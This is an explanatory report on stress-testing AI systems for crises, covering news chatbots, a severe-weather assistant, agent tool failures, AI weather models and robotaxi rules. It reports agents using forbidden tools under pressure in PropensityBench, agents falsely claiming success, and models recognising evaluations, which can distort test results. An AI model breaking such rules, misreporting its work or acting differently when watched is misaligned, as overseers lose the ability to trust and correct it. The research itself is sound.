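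Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much chatbots' accuracy on current news depends on search. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories. With search, the best models got more than 90% right. In a comparison with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%, so the models could still rule out some unlikely answers. People in an emergency don't have a list of options to choose from. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day test with search on, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average.

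These were ordinary news days, but the errors would matter in a crisis. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, attributes 39% of the wrong answers to finding no relevant source and 33% to using a source on the same topic that gave different facts. During a disaster, the number of dead or the list of closed roads can change hourly, so a morning article may well be out of date by the afternoon. Accuracy also varied by language, from 79% in Hindi to between 89% and 91% in the other five regional services.

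People in an emergency may also ask questions that assume a rumour is true. The researchers inserted one false detail into each of a set of questions from the US and Canada. Four leading models scored 88% to 96% on the normal questions, but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the questions with a false detail. Noticing the false detail did not ensure a correct answer, as Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

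### Have the answers improved?

Web search has led chatbots to decline fewer questions. For *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim almost doubled to 35%.

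The same figures also imply that the share of sound answers rose. If the rate of false answers in 2024 was a little over half of the 35% in 2025, about half of the responses in 2024 were neither false nor refusals, compared with 65% in 2025. Which year was better depends on what people do after a refusal. Someone who then turns to an official source loses little, while someone who gets a confident false answer may stop looking.

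Results from 2026 are more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. But the stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR published its results at the end of August, so people had had weeks or months to refute many of them. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) included claims from the month the Israel–Iran war broke out, and NewsGuard blamed the surge of breaking news for the high share of false answers. The chatbots probably did better in NPR's test partly because the models had improved and partly because the claims were older.

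Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including claims about wars. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims, so a published correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### A weather assistant that can't see the warning

Models know a good deal about disasters in general. On exam-style questions about technological disasters in *DisastQA* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% from memory and 99.6% when given the right passage. In an emergency, models mostly lack current information. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested what happens when they don't receive it.

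Fadurudeen built an assistant that gives advice on severe weather, and recorded alerts from the US National Weather Service over four days in October 2026. The test replayed 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied that an alert or hazard existed. In cases without an alert, any stated severity above "none" counted as a false alarm, even "minor".

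| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | False alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the product's own instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0% | 88% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 38% | 97% |
| No alerts, but told to admit this | 45% | 100% |

The first two rows contain the same alerts, so the difference in false alarms comes from the instructions and the form the model had to fill in. One sentence in the product's instructions, which told the model not to invent urgency, accounts for part of the difference, and a developer can add or remove such a sentence in minutes.

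Instructions helped much less when the model couldn't see alerts. Telling it to admit this did not reduce false reassurance, which rose from 38% to 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 12 of its 69 answers were mainly such an admission. The response form may be part of the reason, since it still required the model to state a main concern and a severity.

A similar instruction worked better in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, a set of 100 tasks with broken tools. According to Fadurudeen's summary, the instruction cut false reports of success from 22.8% to 9.3%, and requiring structured evidence for each claim cut them to 0.8%. One likely reason is that those tools reported an error, while the weather assistant got no sign that anything was missing. The cancer centre's algorithm had the same problem in 2020, when it gave low risk scores to patients without a recent blood test.

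None of the test's conditions combined the product's own instructions with a failed alert feed, though a storm could well produce that combination. The instructions tell the model to say plainly when there are no active alerts, so if the feed broke and returned an empty list, the assistant might well deny a real warning. A similar error prompted the study. During a flash flood warning, a version of the assistant without alert data told a user in Tucson that there were no alerts.

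The exact percentages may be imprecise. Fadurudeen built the assistant, labelled every answer alone and rewrote the categories after a first pass, which lowered the product's own rate from 9% to zero. The computer recording the alerts was asleep for 77% of the four days, so brief warnings, such as those for tornadoes, are probably under-represented. No alert was in the "extreme" class. Still, having alerts at all made such a large difference that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain it.

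The study also found that such a system is hard to monitor. An automatic search for reassuring phrases caught only 4 of the 57 falsely calm answers, because they described mild conditions or no immediate threat rather than denying an alert outright. Someone therefore has to read a chatbot's answers to know how many were wrong, whereas a hospital can count sepsis alerts with almost no effort.

*AI4Fire* (2026) tested 35 models on wildfire tasks. A database query tool raised the accuracy of the six main models on database questions from at most 16% to at least 88.5%, but supplying data or tools made results worse on some other tasks. Simple rules and small trained models were also hard to beat. A fire service with a good formula for fire danger therefore has little reason to replace it with a chatbot, though it might use one to look up records.

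### Tools that fail one at a time

Agents need tools both to find information and to act. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks, such as booking a flight or closing a customer's complaint, and repeated them under different conditions, for 1,280 runs in total. The two models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

Rewording the tasks to include irrelevant details and corrections partway through reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, or from 155 to 141 of 160 runs. When the tools were also faulty, the rate was 84.0%. The effect of rewording is relevant to emergencies because a frightened person reporting a flood may well ramble and correct themselves.

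In a separate comparison, Gupta tested one type of tool fault at a time. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs when tools timed out and 75 of 80 when tools imposed rate limits, refusing requests from users who had sent too many. The four-run difference is too small to establish which fault is worst. But agents sometimes abandoned the task after hitting a rate limit, and a surge in demand is likely to trigger rate limits.

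The faults in this test were independent. Each tool call had roughly a 17.5% chance of failing, so three attempts in a row would all fail only about 0.5% of the time (0.175³). In a blackout or a network failure, all three attempts fail for the same reason. An agent that does well in the test by retrying can therefore still fail in an outage, much as Waymo's assistants could handle scattered requests but not those from a whole district.

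Repeated attempts can also prolong the trouble. If each call fails with probability p and an agent tries up to n times, then

average calls per request = (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

If an agent tries each request up to four times, it makes about 1.2 calls per request when 17.5% of calls fail and almost 3 when 80% fail. An overloaded service that turns away most calls would therefore receive nearly three times its already excessive traffic. An agent that waits longer after each failure adds less to the load, but it also delays the response to its user.

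### Deadlines and forbidden shortcuts

An agent in a hurry may break a rule to get a job done, as a person might. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs with one safe tool and one forbidden tool. The instructions named the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish only by breaking the rule, and the right choice was to keep trying or give up. In each run the agent got up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. The six kinds of pressure included tight deadlines, financial losses and scarce resources.

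Agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of cases without these messages and 46.9% with them. With the messages, the rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked, the models correctly identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average to 64.2%, although the warning about its effects stayed the same.

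Some of the rise may be due to repetition rather than pressure. A run with pressure lasted for up to 13 rounds instead of one, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted. A constant 3.5% chance of giving in during each extra round would be enough to produce the whole increase:

1 − (1 − 0.186) × (1 − 0.035)¹² ≈ 0.469

Agents that broke the rule tended to do so early, after two or three messages on average, and often immediately after a new message. This suggests that the pressure mattered, and a control run with 12 neutral reminders would show how much.

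PropensityBench only partly resembles an emergency. Some of its pressures, such as deadlines and shortages, are typical of a crisis, but offers of more power and threats to replace the agent are less typical. Breaking an ordinary rule is also sometimes right in a crisis, as when Michigan's hospital silenced its sepsis alerts, and an agent can do harm by insisting on a routine signature while a building floods. The benchmark's forbidden tools were all meant to be clearly harmful, so its scores don't measure whether an agent can tell which rules should be broken in an emergency. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

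### When everyone asks at once

Access to an AI service can be restricted during a crisis. Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, though this rule was not in force when they collected their data in early 2026. Many people are likely to ask Grok to check claims just after an attack or a disaster, so those who don't pay could lose access when they have most reason to ask. How much they lose depends on the quality of the answers, and about a third of the early answers about the airport video were wrong.

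A refusal at least tells users to look elsewhere. A service could also save computing power by searching less often, and its users might not notice. Suppose a chatbot can run 10,000 searches a minute, and in an emergency 24,000 questions a minute need one. If it answers 93% correctly with a search and 55% without, its accuracy on those questions is

(10,000 × 0.93 + 14,000 × 0.55) / 24,000 ≈ 71%

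The service would seem to work normally, but its error rate would have risen from 7% to 29%. This case is hypothetical, but both error rates are close to what Suzgun and colleagues measured. As CJR points out, AI companies don't disclose how their products decide when to search, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a busy service had started doing this.

Limits set in advance can have a similar effect. The weather assistant's answers had a length cap, which Fadurudeen reports fails on the most complex alerts. In 3 of the 69 alert cases, the assistant returned nothing. A developer who tested it only in quiet weather might never have seen this.

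### Few measurements from live crises

There are far fewer measurements from live crises than simulations, and almost all of the live measurements concern chatbots answering questions. Researchers counted Grok's answers during a war, journalists questioned chatbots within hours of Maduro's capture, and fact-checkers asked chatbots about false claims that were circulating online. None of these measurements show what people did with the answers. Fadurudeen's replay falls between a simulation and a live measurement, because the alerts were real but nobody was relying on the advice.

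The evidence above on general-purpose agents comes entirely from simulations, in which researchers decided which tools would fail and when. Simulations let researchers repeat a situation and change one thing at a time, which is impossible in a real emergency. But these simulations didn't include many people and agents needing the same service at once, which caused much of the damage in San Francisco and at California's benefit office.

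Evidence is scarce partly because most conversations with chatbots are private. DFRLab could compare 312 answers to one question because Grok had posted them publicly. Outsiders can't see how ChatGPT or Claude answers the same question. The companies behind them could measure how their chatbots' answers changed during the first hours of a disaster, just as Waymo could publish its minute-by-minute requests from the blackout.

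## What tests of frontier systems should borrow

With so few measurements from live crises, most evidence about frontier systems, meaning products built on the most capable general-purpose models, will have to come from tests. A stress test deliberately worsens the conditions around a system and measures how its results change. The case for modelling such tests on the older records has four premises:

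1. A system's scores in ordinary conditions do not predict its results in a crisis.
2. Many of the recorded failures lay in the workflow around the model.
3. Those failures have a structure that a test can reproduce.
4. Frontier systems work inside workflows with the same structure.

Each premise faces a serious objection, and the claim about ordinary scores is too strong as it stands.

### Ordinary scores and extreme storms

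In 2020 most medical models ranked patients nearly as well as they had before the pandemic, so their earlier AUROC was a fair guide to their AUROC during it. General-purpose models should do even better, because they can adapt to a new fact as soon as someone supplies it.

Weather forecasting is a good place to test the premise, because researchers can choose which storms a model learns from. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of an AI weather model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they left out every snapshot with very low air pressure in the tropics, which removed nearly all storms of categories 3 to 5 (5 is the strongest). This took out a quarter of the data, so they trained another version with a quarter removed at random and the strong storms kept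 in. They tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All versions scored about the same on ordinary weather and weaker storms. The versions trained on strong storms also forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they underestimated them somewhat. The version trained without strong storms predicted where the Category 5 storms would go but made them far too weak. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken, and nothing in its output indicated the error.

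FourCastNet is an older model, but *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in three other AI models. Across all of 2020, these models mostly beat the leading physics-based model on temperature and wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model was better at almost every forecast length. The AI models made larger errors when the weather broke a record by a wider margin.

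Models don't always fail in extreme conditions, however. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would be 12 to 72 hours ahead. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, ranks it as the best model for the track of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October. In 2026, it again beat other public models and the official track forecasts up to 6 September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

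A storm's strength is harder to forecast than its path. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes a European AI model that did very well on tracks in 2025 and showed no skill at all on strength. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, report that DeepMind's model does well on both. Its average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble. They also tested forecasts of storms that strengthen very quickly, using

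critical success index = correct warnings / (correct warnings + false warnings + missed events)

The index rose from just under 0.3 for the leading operational models to 0.5. Alet and colleagues argue that this challenges the view that machine learning does poorly on extremes.

DeepMind's model doesn't contradict the experiment with the missing storms, because it learned from a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, many of them severe, as well as from general weather data. A model can handle extreme conditions if its training included similar ones, but we can't tell from its ordinary scores whether it can handle conditions worse than any it was trained on.

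Averages can also hide a difference between two good models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models on storms from 2021 to 2023. Their global scores differed by about 1%. Near the storms, the better model led by 3% to 5% for most of the forecast, but it underestimated the strongest winds more than the other did.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that scores from ordinary conditions can't show which systems will work well in a crisis. A general-purpose model can adapt, but only to the information it receives, so the problem remains. For example, the severe-weather assistant gave false reassurance only when it didn't have access to the official alerts.

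### Would a better model be enough?

A critic could accept that workflows failed and still blame the models, since no queue would have formed if Waymo's cars had never needed to request help. The records may also exaggerate the role of workflows, because a stalled car or a frozen payment is easier to notice than a wrong prediction. The premise is therefore only that *many* of the failures lay in the workflow.

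An invented example shows how much better the model would have to be. An assistant handles 1,000 cases an hour and passes 5% of them to staff, who can resolve 60 an hour. In a crisis it receives 3,000 cases an hour and passes on 15%, because the cases are more unusual. In the table, the crisis lasts four hours and conditions then return to normal.

| | Ordinary day | More cases only | More uncertainty only | Both |
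|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per hour | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share passed to staff | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Cases passed to staff per hour | 50 | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| Cases staff can resolve per hour | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Backlog after four hours | 0 | 360 | 360 | 1,560 |
| Hours needed to clear it | 0 | 36 | 36 | 156 |

To keep the queue from growing, the assistant could pass on at most 2% of cases (60 of 3,000), less than half its rate on an ordinary day, even though these cases are harder. A better model would help, but few operators could count on an improvement that large.

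Testing volume and uncertainty separately can miss the problem, because neither test includes the staff who have to handle the doubtful cases. An engineer who sends the software 3,000 easy cases an hour would find that it answers promptly. A colleague who gives it a few hundred strange cases would find that it sensibly passes the doubtful ones on to staff, so the software would succeed in both tests.

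Suppose the operator does count the cases that reach staff, and finds 150 an hour in each test. A careful manager hires enough people to resolve 150 an hour, and the new staff pass both tests. In the crisis the two increases multiply, so staff receive 450 cases an hour (50 × 3 × 3) and fall behind by 300 every hour.

The same thing happens with small changes. If only one of the two, volume or the share passed on, rises by 15%, staff receive 57.5 cases an hour and can cope. If both rise by 15%, staff receive 66 an hour and a queue begins to grow.

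Recovery time also matters. On an ordinary day, staff can handle only 10 extra cases an hour, so the backlog from four bad hours takes them six and a half days to clear, even working around the clock. A test that stopped at the end of the crisis would leave out most of the waiting.

### The next crisis will be different

Banks have faced official stress tests since the 2008 financial crisis. In the United States, the Federal Reserve calculates how much capital each large bank would have left to absorb further losses after a hypothetical recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by about a third. Banks that lose more in the test have to hold more capital.

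Designers of AI tests could borrow several features of bank stress tests. A stress test combines bad events that happen together in a real recession, so it captures losses that separate tests would miss. Every bank faces the same scenario, which makes the results comparable. The test also measures how much capital each bank has left, which matters in a crisis. For an AI system that falls back on human staff, the equivalent would be how much spare capacity those staff have left.

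The bank tests also illustrate the main objection to copying past crises, which is that the next crisis may be different. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had not yet taken a supervisory test, but the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 would probably have missed the danger because it kept short-term interest rates near zero. Waymo's fix for dead traffic lights had the same weakness and did little for cars stuck in the crowds of 4 July.

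A test can reduce this risk by reproducing the load a crisis creates, rather than its cause. Causes as different as a flood, a virus and a cyberattack could all triple the number of cases and keep half the staff at home. The blackout and the fireworks both left many cars needing help at once.

The storm experiment suggests which similarities matter. Versions of FourCastNet trained on strong tropical storms in one ocean did much better in another ocean than the version trained on no strong tropical storms. On 3 of the 13 storms from the western Pacific, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as the version trained on everything. But every version was also trained on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, and these did not help. Sun and colleagues think this is because those storms form by a different physical process. By analogy, a test with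 dramatic messages about an earthquake may be poor preparation for one if the requests arrive independently, while a dull test with many requests from one cause may be much better.

Testers can also create crises that nobody has seen. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a program to search for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. A program could similarly start with the records of an ordinary day at a hospital or call centre and search for the smallest combination of changes that would overwhelm the staff.

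Computer-generated cases could extend a short record. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the most severe rainstorms from a model, then had it generate storms from their first hours of rain. Many of the results were as long and intense as the withheld storms. The model was instructed to produce an extreme storm, so this doesn't show that it would have forecast one unprompted, but that matters less for designing scenarios.

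Retraining a frontier model without any mention of floods would be very expensive, but developers can leave floods out of the crises that the product's builders study. One team could set the instructions, thresholds and staffing after studying blackouts and pandemics, and another could then test the product with a flood. If the product copes only with the kinds of crisis its builders studied, their preparation was too narrow.

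### Do frontier systems have the same bottlenecks?

Adding copies of an AI assistant is easier than adding nurses. A company can start more copies within minutes, and one copy could check another's doubtful cases, so the queue for staff might disappear. If it does, and the remaining errors are easy to correct, the operator has little need for a test designed around staff.

Many uses will keep a person in the workflow anyway, because somebody has to sign a prescription, release a blocked payment or move a stalled car. Customers may also have a right to speak to a person. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) describes a law that requires large businesses in California to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment. In the invented crisis, staff could resolve 15 cases in those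 15 minutes while 112 arrived. The company could offer the other customers an appointment after the crisis, but that may not help someone whose card has stopped working during an evacuation.

Copies of one model also share weaknesses. If a new kind of document confuses the assistant, it will probably confuse the copy that checks the assistant's work. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models from different developers tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less protection than it would if the errors were independent.

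The premise holds for only some deployments. An operator can usually check this by listing every case the assistant can't finish alone, who finishes it, and how many they can handle in an hour.

### Six conditions to test

The records suggest six conditions that a test should include.

| Condition | What to vary | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| More cases | Arrivals per hour, from double to ten times the usual number, in short and long surges | Unanswered cases, longest wait, time to recovery |
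| Changed prevalence | The share of urgent or fraudulent cases, up and down | Missed cases, positive predictive value, calibration |
| Many requests from one cause | The same number of requests, first spread out and then all within minutes | Size of the queue, repeat requests, how many cases one answer can settle |
| Missing tools | Search, databases and alert feeds, removed singly and together, with and without an error message | False reassurance, false reports of success, wrongful refusals |
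| Fewer staff | The number of reviewers and the time each case takes | Cases that nobody opens, errors in hurried decisions |
| Late outcomes | The delay before operators learn which answers were right | Days until they notice a planted fault, harmful changes made meanwhile |

An unanswered case is one that nobody resolves in time for the answer to be useful. Setting the time limit requires judgement, because a parking appeal can wait a month but a question about a gas leak can't wait an hour. A refusal is wrongful if the assistant could have answered safely or the person was entitled to what they asked for. Experts can find wrongful refusals by reviewing a random sample of refused cases without knowing that the assistant refused them. Time to recovery runs from the end of the disturbance until waiting times return to normal.

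The queue may never clear if staff are also missing. Suppose illness cuts the staff in the example to two thirds, enough to resolve 40 cases an hour. After the surge ends, 50 cases an hour still arrive, so the queue keeps growing. A test that restores the staff as soon as the surge ends would make recovery look much too easy.

Six conditions, each on or off, give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. That is too many to try with real staff, but most of the testing can be done on a computer. The tester gives the assistant 1,000 crisis cases, measures the share it passes on to staff, and uses that share in a simulated queue. If the share is 15%, the sampling error is about plus or minus 2 percentage points, so at 3,000 cases an hour staff would receive between roughly 380 and 520. Any number in that range would overwhelm 60 places. The operator can then run live drills for the few worst combinations, since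 a simulation won't show how people work when they are tired or their phones stop working.

Every test also needs cases without an emergency, because otherwise a system that treats everything as an emergency can score well. Forecasters call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Judging models only on days when extreme weather occurred favours a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on events for which the forecast broke a record, whether or not the weather did, and the physics-based model still performed better. The severe-weather assistant also needed such a check, because its false alarms appeared only on days without alerts.

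### When a model recognises the test

An assistant may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better.

Test recognition affects some measurements much more than others. A model that suspects it is being tested might obey a rule it would otherwise break, or pass more doubtful cases to staff to appear careful. It can't change how many cases a staff member resolves in an hour, or how long a broken database takes to recover. But the share of cases it passes on affects the length of the queue, so test recognition can distort workflow tests too.

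Testers can make it harder for the assistant to recognise a drill by replaying real cases with their misspellings, irrelevant details and half-finished sentences left in. They can also check whether it recognises the drill by comparing how it handles similar ordinary cases there and in live use. If it passes on 5% of cases in live use and 8% in the drill, the drill is probably distorting its behaviour. The usual sample-size formula gives about 1,050 cases from each to detect that difference, or an hour of ordinary traffic. Matching rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because crisis cases are stranger than ordinary ones and may look more like a test.

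A model that has learned to spot artificial emergencies might also make the reverse mistake and treat a real one as an exercise. A model can mistake a real disaster for an invented one if its training data doesn't cover it, as when Perplexity's software flagged a question about Maduro's capture as likely fraud. Testers could check for this by giving a model genuine reports of surprising events from after its knowledge cutoff and counting how often it dismisses them.

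### What current evaluations cover

Developers' published evaluations of frontier models mostly test what a model can do, whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and whether it deceives its users or pursues its own aims. Few of them involve a crisis in the place where the model is deployed.

Of the six conditions, researchers have studied missing tools the most. ReliabilityBench broke agents' tools, Suzgun and colleagues switched off search, and Fadurudeen removed weather alerts. PropensityBench added deadlines and shortages, though only as messages to the agent. *ELICITED* examined whether a model's confidence could show which patients a nurse should see, but did not limit the number of nurses. None of these tests handed over a surge of cases to a limited number of staff, and none measured how long a service took to recover.

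Software companies routinely run load tests to check whether their computers can handle heavy traffic. These tests usually measure response times and failed requests. If an assistant replies within two seconds that a colleague will be in touch, a load test records a success even if no colleague is free.

### Systems that stop and wait

A badly designed stress test would reward systems for doing nothing, because an assistant that refuses every case makes no wrong decisions and a self-driving car that stays still rarely hits anyone.

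Suppose two assistants face the 3,000 cases an hour. The cautious one passes 450 to staff and answers 2,550, getting 2% (51) wrong. Staff resolve 60 of the 450, and 390 go unanswered. The bold one passes only 60 to staff and answers the other 390 itself, getting 30% of them wrong. Its answers are 94.3% accurate overall, compared with 98% for the cautious assistant, so a ranking by accuracy would put the cautious one first. But the bold one gives 273 more people a correct answer and 117 more a wrong one. The bold one is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

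That condition holds for some questions and not for others. Let p be the chance that the assistant's own answer is wrong, t the expected wait for staff in hours, and w the number of hours of waiting that would do as much harm as a wrong answer. If staff always answer correctly, the assistant should answer by itself when

p × w < t

If a wrong answer is as bad as a ten-hour wait and staff reply within 15 minutes, the assistant should hand a case to staff when its own chance of error is above 2.5%. One hour into the crisis, the wait is about six and a half hours, and that threshold rises to 65%. For a decision where an error is as harmful as a 1,000-hour wait, such as a dangerous dose of a drug, the threshold at that point is 0.65%. A well-designed assistant would therefore pass on fewer minor cases as the queue grew but keep passing on the dangerous ones. A test can check this by varying the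 wait time given to the assistant.

Besides answering fully or waiting, the assistant can give the part of an answer it is sure of, or direct someone to an official source. For a car, the equivalent is pulling over to the kerb. A score should give credit for these partial responses, or developers will have no reason to build them.

### What robotaxi operators now have to do

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and that it requires stronger operator support from 2028. Companies must also keep data on staffing and response times and give it to state regulators, according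 to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). These records would contain much of the information that outsiders lacked after the blackout.

Thirty minutes is a long time to block a fire engine, and there is no penalty if the car moves after 25. An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required operators to clear certain obstructions within 5 minutes if the car could drive, and within 30 if it needed a tow truck or a technician, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Those limits come closer to measuring time to recovery.

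Penalties for blocking the road could push companies to make their cars too bold. Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 counter that pressure by letting police cite a company for its cars' moving violations. Companies must also respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can issue electronic orders to keep cars out of an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In Texas, the new rules include licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

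A federal bill from July 2026 would set similar duties nationwide. Representative Kevin Mullin's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) would require a company to answer its emergency line within 30 seconds at any hour. Officials could ask it to keep its cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and it would have to comply within two minutes or use the cars there only to remove them. Each company would also have to write a guide for emergency workers that covers natural disasters, evacuations and major infrastructure failures, and give it to local agencies and the US Secretary of Transportation, who would publish it online. San Francisco's mayor and its transit and public safety officials support the bill, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

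The orders to avoid an area work well for events with one cause, since one message reaches the whole fleet. The 30-second rule is weaker because a company can satisfy it by hiring people to answer the phone, even if nobody is free to move the car in question. The bill sets no minimum number of cars a company must be able to help at once.

California's lawmakers also considered a minimum staffing ratio. One version of Senate Bill 1246 required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, so a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people. Waymo had about 70 on duty in February 2026. The Reason Foundation, which generally favours lighter regulation, objects in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a ratio ignores how often the cars need help, and mentions requests per hour, trip or mile as measures of performance. It is right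 that a fleet that rarely needs help needs fewer people, but an average over ordinary trips would have given no warning of the blackout. The relevant measures are how many requests arrive in the worst hour and how long the last one waits.

San Francisco has called for proof that a fleet can handle a large incident. Waymo could provide some of it without putting a car on the road, by replaying the requests of 20 December 2025 to its current staff and publishing the longest wait. The drill would also have to include some of the problems of 4 July, such as flat batteries, roads too crowded for tow trucks and a failing phone network, to test whether the company has prepared for more than dead traffic lights. An independent observer should choose the combination and keep it secret until the drill begins, so that staff can't rehearse it.
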